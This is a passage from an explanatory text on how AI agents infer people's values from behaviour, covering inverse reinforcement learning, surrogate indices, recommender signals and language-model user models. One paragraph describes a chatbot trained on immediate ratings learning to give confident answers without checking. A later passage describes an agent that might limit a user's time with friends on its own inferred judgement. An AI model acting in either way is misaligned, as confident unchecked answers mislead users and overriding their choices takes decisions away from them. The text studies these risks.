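Other people can also help an agent by teaching it what counts as loyal, comfortable or sustainable. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide this task into two steps. First, the agent starts with a list of named values and learns a reward function for each one from experts, who compare pairs of action sequences and judge how much better one serves that value than the other. The researchers call this set of reward functions the *grounding*. Second, the agent watches a particular person and uses maximum entropy IRL to find the weights she gives to the values. The weights and the grounding together describe her *value system*.

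They illustrate the idea with a driver who has two routes.

| | City centre | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total, with efficiency counting double | −5.6 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is more efficient and efficiency matters more to him than sustainability. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that he cares most about sustainability. An agent that knows how efficient and sustainable each route is can see that the choice is consistent with either value mattering more to him, and can use his other trips to narrow down how much weight he gives each.

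Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning tower block weigh professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving people almost regardless of the consequences). The agent learned the grounding from 10,000 comparisons for each value. It then recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly, finding 0.201 and 0.800, for example, when the true weights were 0.2 and 0.8. Its preferences between random pairs of action sequences matched theirs more than 99 per cent of the time.

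The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The agent learned to choose routes as good as theirs in every case, but it sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The agent estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the driver rarely had to choose between efficiency and sustainability. Many of his choices affected sustainability, but few showed whether he cared about it, which is another way for a facet to stay hidden. The agent still predicted 95 per cent of his preferences between random pairs of routes, so the mistake would do little harm until a road opened that was faster but used more fuel.

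The results depend on favourable conditions. The simulated people chose almost entirely according to the listed values, everyone agreed on what each value meant, and the comparisons were exact. The agent also learned the weights from each simulated person's complete policy, so the experiments don't show how well it would do with a short record. A value missing from the list would create the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Learning what a value means separately from how much weight a person gives it is still promising for loyalty. An agent could learn from thousands of other people what counts as standing by a friend, and would then need the commuter's own rare choices only to estimate a single weight.

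### Creating the occasion

Experimenters can try to create occasions that rarely arise. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, did this for altruism, using a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two chefs in separate halves of a kitchen had 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as they could. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further. It called for help whenever it passed the counter between them with empty hands. The participant could leave an onion there, but that took time away from making soup. A single minute of play could therefore contain several tests of altruism, each requiring a visible sacrifice.

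The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, because earlier studies had found differences in altruism between these groups. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. Participants shared about twice as many onions after a round in which the other chef had helped them, while those who had received no help hardly changed how much they shared. A person's behaviour in a single round may therefore reflect recent experience as well as lasting values.

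Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to learn one reward function for each group. The function learned from Latino participants gave a higher reward to an onion on the shared counter and led to more sharing, including in six new kitchen layouts. They also tried the learned rewards in a task where an agent with a regular income decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent trained on Latino participants again gave more often. But the researchers had translated "the other chef has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource" themselves, so the agent didn't discover that onions and money could express the same value. They also tested only agents on the money task, so the result doesn't show whether people who share onions are more generous with money.

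The study learned the average behaviour of groups, but an assistant would need to learn about one person. More rounds could provide the extra data, but they wouldn't raise the stakes. If the other chef called for help ten times a minute, two minutes of play would contain as many tests as a century of friendship. Those two minutes would reveal as much about the player only if all tests were equally informative, which is hard to believe here. A player who gives up an onion loses a few seconds and perhaps some points, and someone who does that without a thought may still hesitate when a friend asks to stay for three months.

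## Training the mapping on cases where the value is known

An agent may never see the commuter's loyalty tested, but it might know of other people whose loyalty has been. It could then treat the mapping from behaviour to values as an ordinary prediction problem, estimating how much a person values something from her recorded history. To fit the mapping, the agent needs examples labelled with the right answer or something close to it. Each label is an *anchor*, an observation that the agent trusts as a direct, if imperfect, sign of the latent value.

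Suppose each anchor $a$ equals the latent value $v$ plus an error $e$. If the agent fits the mapping $g$ by minimising the squared error, then with enough examples $g$ gives the average anchor among people with history $h$:

$$g(h) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[v \mid h] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid h]$$

Errors unrelated to the history average out. If people rate how much they value exercise from 0 to 10 and are randomly a point too high or too low, the mapping will still be right on average. But if gym members exaggerate by 2 points because they feel they ought to care, the mapping will add 2 points for anyone with a gym membership, however many examples the agent collects.

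### Choosing an anchor

Every anchor is itself behaviour, so an agent needs a reason to trust it more than the rest of the record.

| Anchor | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a known goal | How a person acts when her aim isn't in doubt | She may plan differently when she cares more, or less |
| Considered self-report | What she thinks she values | She may not know, or may want to look good |
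| Later satisfaction | How a choice turned out by her later standards | Her standards may have changed, and she hasn't seen the alternative |
| Return after a break | Whether she thinks coming back is worth it | Habit, craving or a lack of alternatives can also bring her back |

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. He may want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. What he says the next morning is probably better evidence of what he wanted than the number of chips he ate, although he might be too polite or embarrassed to answer honestly.

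Some anchors, such as marking a tweet as a favourite, are less reliable signs of value than they seem. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that Twitter users also favourited tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Developers could discover this by asking users why they pressed the button, but not by collecting more clicks.

### Learning how a person plans

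The agent can learn about a person's planner, which turns her values into actions, from tasks with a known goal. Suppose the commuter allows 24 minutes for a journey that takes 30, and arrives 6 minutes late for a film. She may not mind missing the trailers, or she may have misjudged the journey. If she is also 6 minutes late for trains and job interviews half an hour away, when she surely wanted to be on time, the agent can attribute the lateness to poor planning and infer that she wanted to see the trailers.

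Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn human biases without anyone naming them in advance. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An agent that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

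Their network takes a description of the environment and a reward function, and returns a policy. First, the agent trains the network on tasks with known rewards until its policies match what the person did. The agent then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in other tasks until the network's policies match her behaviour there. This works only if she plans the same way in both sets of tasks.

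A second version does not use known rewards. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, it has to assume something else, and Shah and colleagues assume that the person is close to optimal. They train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly, and five were biased: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a version with softmax noise, making 12 kinds. To score a method, the researchers planned optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measured what share of the maximum true reward this plan earned.

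| How the agent modelled planning | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on softmax planning | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation of near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

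Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed one. However, an exact planner beat every network on the six people without noise, even though five of them were biased. The reason may be the one Shah and colleagues suggest for a similar result, which is that these people usually still reached the best square, and an agent that knows the best square can plan well. They conclude that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. Their figures support this for people without noise, but for noisy people the learned planners did far better than the exact one.

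Without the near-optimal starting point, the second version inferred rewards that earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet on new grids it predicted the perfect planner's moves better than any other method, getting 72 per cent of them right. The exact calculation got only 26 per cent right, partly because several moves are often equally good, but the rewards it inferred for the same planner earned 98 per cent of the maximum. An engineer who picked the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

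The experiment used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn about 1,000 tasks with unknown rewards, and no real person supplies that many labels. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases in every task. The commuter may check the timetable twice before an interview and not at all before a film. If so, an agent that learned from her trips to interviews would draw the wrong conclusions about her trips to films.

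### One anchor for many signals

A website that lacks thousands of tasks with known goals may still have one button that people press only to express a real preference. On Twitter, users could click "See less often" on a recommended tweet. Milli and colleagues used this button as the anchor for a model of whether a user values a tweet, and fitted the model to three days of notifications sent to millions of users.

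The model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. The latent variable $V$ is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if not. Arrows run from $V$ to every behaviour except looking at the notifications tab, which people open for many other reasons. More arrows run from opening a notification to actions possible only afterwards, such as replying.

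We can use one button to work out what the other signals indicate about value. Suppose users never click "See less often" on a tweet they value, and click it on 10 per cent of the opened tweets they don't value. If they click it on 40 out of 1,000 opened tweets, they didn't value about 400 of them, so an opened tweet has a 60 per cent chance of being valued. If they click it on 2 out of 100 tweets they replied to, they didn't value about 20 of those, so a tweet they replied to has an 80 per cent chance of being valued.

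In general, let $A$ be the anchor and $b$ any combination of the other behaviours. Then

$$P(A{=}1, b) = P(A{=}1 \mid b, V{=}1)\,P(b, V{=}1) + P(A{=}1 \mid b, V{=}0)\,P(b, V{=}0)$$

and the same holds with $A=0$ throughout. If the agent knows how often people click on valued and unvalued tweets, it has two equations for two unknowns, $P(b, V{=}1)$ and $P(b, V{=}0)$. They have a unique solution as long as those two click rates differ, whatever else the user did. Two further conditions help the agent find the click rates. No other behaviour may depend on the anchor, and what a click reveals about value must not depend on whether the user had opened the tweet first.

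Even then, the agent needs information from outside the record, such as the 10 per cent in the example. Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all tweets and never click "See less often" on a tweet they value. They then compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a heuristic, because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them without sending anything more valuable. If the rate in the example were 20 per cent, the chance that the user values a tweet would be 80 per cent for an opened tweet and 90 per cent for one with a reply, so replies would still be the stronger sign of value.

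Omitting a single arrow caused much larger errors. In one version of the model, opening a notification had no effect on clicking "See less often", because users could click the button without opening anything. The table shows the probability, inferred from each behaviour, that a user values a tweet. This probability is 0.5 when no behaviour has been observed.

| Behaviour | Without the arrow | With the arrow |
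|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

People often read a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it, so the version without the arrow treated reading as a sign of dislike.

Milli and colleagues had no true values to compare with these numbers, so they kept the model whose results made sense, with replies counting for more than clicks. This check can expose a bad model but doesn't show that the chosen one is correct. They recommend other checks, such as comparing the results with surveys and watching whether more users complain or leave once the platform acts on the results. Relying on the "See less often" button also limits what the model can learn, because someone who enjoys an hour of gossip and regrets it at bedtime has no reason to click the button while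 she is reading.

### Inferring value from who comes back

That kind of regret may affect whether she comes back. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she either comes or stays away, so the platform may not notice a problem until she quits. They observe that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, treat returning as a matter of degree. In their model, each session makes further visits more likely for a while. One pull comes from how moreish the session was and fades quickly, while another comes from how useful it was and fades slowly. At time $t$, the expected number of visits per day is

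$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \left[ m_i\, b_1 e^{-b_1 (t - t_i)} + u_i\, b_2 e^{-b_2 (t - t_i)} \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the person's usual rate of visits, and $t_i$ is the time of session $i$. That session triggers $m_i$ further visits by being moreish and $u_i$ by being useful, and these two effects fade at rates $b_1 > b_2$.

Suppose $b_1$ is 4 and $b_2$ is 1. A moreish session has $m = 0.4$ and $u = 0.1$, and a useful one has $m = 0.1$ and $u = 0.4$, so each triggers half a visit in total.

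| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a moreish session | Extra visits per day after a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A platform that looked only at the first few hours would prefer the moreish session, but from the next day on the useful one brings more people back.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that an observer with enough visits can separate the impulsive pull from the reflective one if the two fade at different speeds and the sessions vary enough in content. The proof also requires that what the platform shows not depend on when the person visited before, a condition many recommender systems violate. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility. Recommending by engagement achieved only about half as much when the person's impulsive and reflective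 tastes conflicted even slightly.

Nobody has yet tested the model on real users, and it needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each to learn about a single simulated person. At ten sessions a day, a real person would take 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, which would help if those users have similar values.

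They also leave out long-term addiction, where the model would go badly wrong. It assumes that the longer-lasting pull reflects utility, so if Bob's craving outlasted any pleasure from a cigarette, the model would count the craving as utility. Staying away is also ambiguous. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* adds a hidden level of interest that falls with prolonged use, so a pause after a busy month may just mean that someone has had enough for now.

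*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models visits as becoming more frequent only while the user gets enough from each item to offset a natural decline. The user's interest has to recover before visits can become more frequent.

### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

A return visit takes days, but the outcome that would best reveal some values takes decades, as with the commuter's pension. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to estimate the effect of an intervention on a late outcome without waiting for it. They use old records that contain both early signals and the late outcome, and a new trial that contains only the early signals. From the old records they learn the average late outcome $Y$ for people with early signals $s$ and background $x$:

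$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the new trial, then compare the average for people who received the intervention with the average for those who didn't. An agent could use the same method, with the late outcome being an anchor such as satisfaction five years later.

Suppose old records show that people who spend one more evening a month with friends are 0.5 points more satisfied five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. A new assistant organises dinners, and in a trial it raises the average from four evenings a month to six. The index predicts that the assistant's users will be 1.0 point more satisfied.

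The prediction is right under three assumptions. First, the trial must assign the assistant at random, or as good as at random given people's backgrounds. Second, the same early signals must predict the same late outcome in the old records as in the trial, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. Third, once the early signals are known, knowing whether someone had the assistant must not help predict the late outcome. This assumption, called *surrogacy*, means that the assistant affects the late outcome only through the early signals.

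Surrogacy fails if the assistant also writes its users' birthday messages. Suppose users then write ten fewer personal messages a month, and each message per month adds 0.15 points to their later satisfaction.

| Early signal | Change caused by the assistant | Later satisfaction per unit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Personal messages | −10 | 0.15 | −1.5 |
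| Both | | | −0.5 |

An index based on evenings alone predicts a gain of 1.0 when the assistant causes a loss of 0.5. Adding messages to the index corrects the error, and Athey and colleagues recommend combining several signals for this reason. But they prove that the two datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold. Nobody in the old records had the assistant, and the trial has no late outcomes, so another harmful effect could go unnoticed.

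Comparability can also fail. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learned from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases. Clickbait would get many clicks without making anyone more interested in the product.

A hidden common cause can bias the index even when the whole effect passes through the early signals. For example, sociable people may both go out more and be more satisfied later. If an extra evening adds only 0.1 points, the assistant's dinners add 0.2 points, not 1.0. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such causes lead to overestimates, and how a platform can raise short-term engagement while long-term retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where the common cause has not been measured.

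### How well early signals have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with records from three other sites. Using a year and a half of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they closely estimated the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was also 35 per cent smaller than with the real long-term outcomes, but the extra precision is useful only if the assumptions hold.

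In a larger test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data with those from 63 days and found that they agreed about 95 per cent of the time. But the index identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days. In another business case, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index built from early data soon matched the measured effect on revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did no detectably better than the company's existing policy, so learning what the early signals predict was worthwhile.

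Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction, and that a simple early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, which is where an agent concerned with values would most want to be right:

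- Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.
- Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

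All of these late outcomes measure use. They show that early behaviour can predict later behaviour, which is necessary for predicting later satisfaction but doesn't guarantee it.

Platforms can avoid the problem of sociable users by learning from past experiments, which assign users to groups at random, regardless of how sociable they are. Sigerson and colleagues report that Meta now builds its predictions this way. Chance can still create a false pattern, because a treated group that happens to contain more keen users will show high activity both early and late. Even when analysts shuffle the groups at random, so that no real effect exists, the early and late "effects" are strongly linked. One remedy is to split each experiment in two and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

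### Acting before the final outcome arrives

An assistant usually has to keep making suggestions while it waits for results. A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the outcomes, but if each outcome takes a year, it has nothing to learn from during the first year. Agarwal and colleagues cite McDonald and co-authors (2023) among those who have designed bandits for long-term rewards. One way to shorten the wait is to update on partial outcomes, using older cases to learn how well partial outcomes predict final ones.

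Suppose an assistant suggests either a choir or a running club, and the goal is for people to be satisfied with it a year later. The assistant initially estimates an average satisfaction of 5 for both, with a standard deviation of 1. After a month, the attendance of the first choir members predicts an average satisfaction of 7 after a year, with the same standard deviation. The two estimates are equally precise, so the new estimate for the choir is 6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the assistant suggests each option with the probability that it is the better one, it will now suggest the choir 79 per cent of the time.

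At the end of the year, the choir members report an average satisfaction of 6.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This average replaces the one-month prediction and the estimate becomes 6.4. Using both would count the same people twice. The assistant could favour the choir 11 months earlier than if it had waited for these reports. If early attendance had been misleading, the assistant would have sent too many people to the choir for those 11 months, but it would still have sent some to the running club and could have corrected itself at the end.

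### Asking again in hindsight

When the final anchor is a rating, its timing matters. Suppose the commuter asks a chatbot whether a bicycle shop is open. It could say yes without checking, or admit that it doesn't know and suggest that she phone. She would immediately rate the confident answer 5 out of 5 and the honest one 3. The shop is closed four times in ten, and when she finds it closed, she would change the confident answer's rating to 0. In hindsight, the confident answer averages $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, while the honest one might rise to 4 because it saved her a wasted trip. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings would therefore teach it to give confident answers without checking.

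Developers can collect hindsight ratings by waiting for the outcome, or by simulating what would happen next and showing the result to the person before she rates the answer. Simulation is faster, but any mistake in the simulation carries over into her rating.

Hindsight is also an imperfect anchor, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Such luck averages out over many cases, but the effect of a change in the person's standards does not. The man whom a recommender turned into a believer in conspiracy theories would give it excellent ratings in hindsight. An agent could ask both before and after, and treat a large disagreement as a reason not to use either answer as a label.

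### Where there are no anchors

A mapping may work well on cases like its training examples but fail in the rare cases where the agent needs it most. An agent might learn from diners' later satisfaction that people who take a long time to choose don't much mind what they get. If it applied this to a woman who spends a month deciding whether to give her brother a kidney, it would conclude that she hardly cares. Plenty of restaurant data would make the mapping very accurate in restaurants but wouldn't prevent this mistake.

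Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought an index works well only for the kind of experiment it was learned from, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. Acting on an index can also make it a worse predictor. For example, if people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team can raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification on day seven, without making anyone more likely to stay.

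The available examples are also a biased selection. Platforms tend to stop experiments early when effects are very good or very bad, so they have few long-run examples of serious harm. Short experiments over-represent the most active users and may miss occasional ones. A personal assistant would face a similar bias, since people who answer questions about their values every week probably differ from those who ignore them. The usual margins of error don't account for these biases. Sigerson and colleagues warn that estimates from an index can look much more certain than they are.

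Developers can test for the problem by holding back a whole kind of case instead of a random sample of people, much as Athey and colleagues held back a whole site. For example, they could train a mapping on comfort, health and thrift, then check whether it recovers how much people value their friendships. If it failed, they would know not to trust it on loyalty. Success would give them some reason to trust it there, but they would still need a few people whose loyalty had been seriously tested.

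Learning the mapping for loyalty directly would take more than a few serious tests. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning the weights of several early signals from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as there are signals. Similarly, an agent learning to weigh ten everyday signs of loyalty would need at least ten serious tests of it, and many more to weigh them well. At one test every five years, the commuter would take fifty years to supply ten, so nearly all of the labels would have to come from other people.

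## Language models that infer values from long personal records

People have written many judgements about loyalty in novels, letters, obituaries and online arguments. Large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, learn from this writing. A developer can therefore give one the commuter's messages, calendar and photographs and ask what she cares about, without first collecting labelled examples of loyalty.

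Inverse reinforcement learning needs far more preparation than a language model does. First, somebody has to list the states, the actions and the features that might matter, and the answer can't include anything missing from the list. A language model can read the record as it is. Suppose a log shows that a commuter walked to work three times and, on the first evening, asked a colleague whether the bus strike was still on. The model can infer that she may have thought no buses were running, in which case the walks are weak evidence that she likes exercise. It can do this even if nobody decided in advance to include her beliefs about strikes in the state.

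### Can text supply the missing assumptions?

Behaviour alone can't reveal Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, but people apply them whenever they write about themselves or each other. Memoir writers, for example, usually describe a relapse as a defeat. A model that predicts such writing well has probably learned, at least roughly, which actions people regard as failures. If Bob's record contained nicotine patches, a discarded packet of cigarettes and an apology to his sister, most readers would conclude that he wanted to quit, and a language model probably would too.

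It is less clear how much of this conclusion would come from evidence about Bob. His smoking can't shift the odds between "values smoking" and "addicted". If the model starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of addiction, and smoking is the only evidence, its answer comes entirely from what people have written about other smokers. The apology to his sister is better evidence. If an addicted smoker is ten times as likely to send it as a contented one, the odds rise to 30 to 1, although the model learned that factor of ten from text too.

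These expectations are hard to check. A critic can read the softmax formula and object to it, but a language model's assumptions are spread over billions of numbers, and the reasons it gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. Learning from text doesn't escape the no-free-lunch theorem either, because writing is also behaviour. A developer who trusts the model's answer assumes that people's written judgements about each other's motives are mostly right. This seems a much better assumption than that everyone chooses by softmax, but it could still fail for someone whose culture or temperament is rare in the training text.

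In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models drift towards an average person. They used three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, to test whether models could predict what each user would do next, such as liking a video, buying a product or complaining to customer service. Real users responded positively to fewer than 10 per cent of items, but the models predicted much more activity and wrote politer complaints. The models also made people too similar. For real users, the ratio of variation in one user's behaviour over time to differences between users was 0.29. For simulated users, it was between 0.7 and 0.87.

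However, the models did learn something about individuals. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model scored an action the user took above one she didn't take, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Qwen3-235B, an open model, did so 67 per cent of the time with the user's own history, 52 per cent with no history and 49 per cent with someone else's. A model that is bad at imitating an angry customer may still correctly infer what the customer wants, so its poor imitation doesn't show that its inferences about values are equally bland.

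### General user models

Giving a model months of raw records at once often works badly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, longer histories didn't reliably improve predictions. Developers have therefore built systems that condense the record step by step. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, presented one that turns whatever appears on a person's screen into a growing list of statements about her, which they call a *general user model*. It works as follows:

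1. When she types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot. A model that can process images writes out what is on the screen and what she is doing.
2. A language model checks whether she would expect to share this information, given what the system knows about her habits. It blocks a bank password, for example.
3. The model explains what the observation suggests and writes new statements about her, each with a confidence score.
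4. The system searches its earlier statements for related ones.
5. The model revises the related statements and their scores in the light of the new observation.

If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with confidence 1.0 that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, and with confidence 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. Each statement also has a number for how quickly it goes out of date, since "is a PhD student" lasts for years while "is fixing a memory leak" may be wrong by the evening.

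The language model writes these scores directly, whereas Bayesian IRL calculates probabilities from a prior and a behavioural model. The only way to check the scores is therefore to compare them with the truth. Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to judge statements that the system had inferred from their emails. The participants rated about 76 per cent of the statements as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. This is encouraging, but many such statements are about facts and current activities rather than values. For example, a system could correctly list the weddings a user attends without identifying whether he goes out of affection or duty.

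An assistant built on the model, called Gumbo, uses these inferences to decide when to interrupt. Let $p$ be the probability that a suggestion would help, $B$ the benefit if it does, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a useless interruption and $C_{FN}$ the cost of withholding a useful suggestion. Gumbo interrupts if

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

With $B = 4$, $C_{FP} = 3$ and $C_{FN} = 2$, the assistant should interrupt only if the probability is above one third. If the user hates interruptions and $C_{FP}$ is actually 12, the probability should be above two thirds. The language model estimates all four numbers, so its unstated assumptions about what people mind affect what the assistant does. Five people tried Gumbo for five days, and two of them asked to keep it.

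### Behaviour latticing

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, argue that systems like this one describe what people do but not why, which is the inversion problem again. Their system also begins with factual observations from screenshots. A language model then groups observations from the same day that form a pattern or seem to conflict. For each group it proposes an *insight*, a guess at the motive behind the behaviour. It then groups the daily insights in the same way to produce broader ones covering several days. Each final insight includes the situations it applies to and links to its supporting evidence.

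An observation can belong to several groups, because its meaning depends on what accompanies it. Juggling administrative tasks suggests a habit of taking on too much if the person has also volunteered for extra duties, but looks more like procrastination if they have a list of urgent unfinished work. Considering the whole day also lets the system connect events that have no words in common. After one participant checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his peers' salaries, the system inferred that he often judged himself by external measures. A search for statements similar to "checked Instagram" might have missed the salaries.

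To test the insights, Zhao and colleagues recorded nine people's screens for at least four days. The participants then gave 174 ratings, half for insights and half for statements from a general user model. They rated each insight or statement from −3 to 3 on accuracy and on depth, meaning whether it revealed something important about who they were.

| | Behaviour latticing | General user model |
|---|---|---|
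| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The gain in depth was large and clear. The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$), but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss. A harder problem is that participants were judging explanations of their own motives. One person in a later test said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. That could mean the insight was right, but people also tend to accept vague descriptions of their character that would fit almost anybody. Asking participants to also rate insights from a stranger's record would help to distinguish accurate insights from vague ones.

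The later test involved 12 other people, whom the researchers also observed for at least four days. An agent used insights from the first three days to suggest how it could help with tasks from the last day. A comparison agent had the task details but no insights. For a student preparing a research presentation, the comparison agent offered to draft an outline. The agent with insights offered to simulate questions from her examiners, because it had inferred that she used AI partly to cope with the pressure of gaps in her knowledge. Across 140 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, both agents' suggestions averaged 4.87 for usefulness in the moment. Participants rated the suggestions based on insights higher for meeting their underlying needs, at 4.60 compared with 3.84.

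Some of the mistakes reveal the model's assumptions. One insight described the time a man spent cooking with friends as in tension with his research, and implied that this was bad for him. He agreed about the tension but saw nothing wrong with it. The screenshots could not have shown that research should come first, so that judgement must have come from the model, and only the man could correct it. An agent that acted on it might have started to limit his time with friends to protect his working hours. Another participant found several insights skewed because the system had recorded her only during her spring break, a mistake that more days of recording could correct.

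### A month of daily life

Ratings like these show whether people recognise themselves in a model's conclusions. A stricter test is whether the model can predict what they will say about themselves. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, JARVIS-Bench, in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*. They recruited 70 people to log their meals, work, sleep, shopping and other activities on their phones, and kept the 42 whose records met their standards. These participants logged 28 to 44 days each and answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. The researchers asked 54 language models to predict the answers from different amounts of information. The table gives the results for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the average for all 54.

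| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Average of 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| First 14 days of the record | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| Full record | 55.0% | 47.2% |
| Full record and a description of the person | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| All of that and a summary of her survey answers | 73.2% | 61.7% |

The first row shows how accurate the models were using only their general expectations about people. They scored about 10 points above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The best model was no better than the average here, and did better only once it had evidence about the individual. Most of the benefit of observation came early. The first two weeks of records added 16.2 points for GPT-6 Astra, and the remaining two to four weeks added 3.8.

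The summary in the last row came from the participant's answers to the same 100 questions, so that row doesn't measure inference from behaviour. The summary was deliberately vague and didn't mention any question or option. Even with the summary, the best model got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

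The gain from the behavioural record should also be discounted heavily, because about half the recorded events never happened. Real logs had many gaps, so Zhang and colleagues used language models to write extra events that fitted each person. Those models received a summary of the person's survey answers and included clues to some of those answers in the events. The participants confirmed that their expanded records seemed plausible, but the tested models were partly recovering information that other models had put there. The researchers also tested four models with the synthetic events removed.

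| Model | Nothing about the person | Real events only | Real and synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

For the first three models, a month of real events added only 3 to 5 points to what they could guess about a stranger. The smaller number of events doesn't seem to explain this, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.8 per cent from the first 14 days of the mixed record, which on average contained no more events than the real part of the full record. Zhang and colleagues interpret the synthetic events as adding detail to a signal that was already there, noting that removing them lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points when the models also had the survey summary. But the summary already contained much of the same information. GPT-6 Astra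 was not among the four models, and might infer more from the real events.
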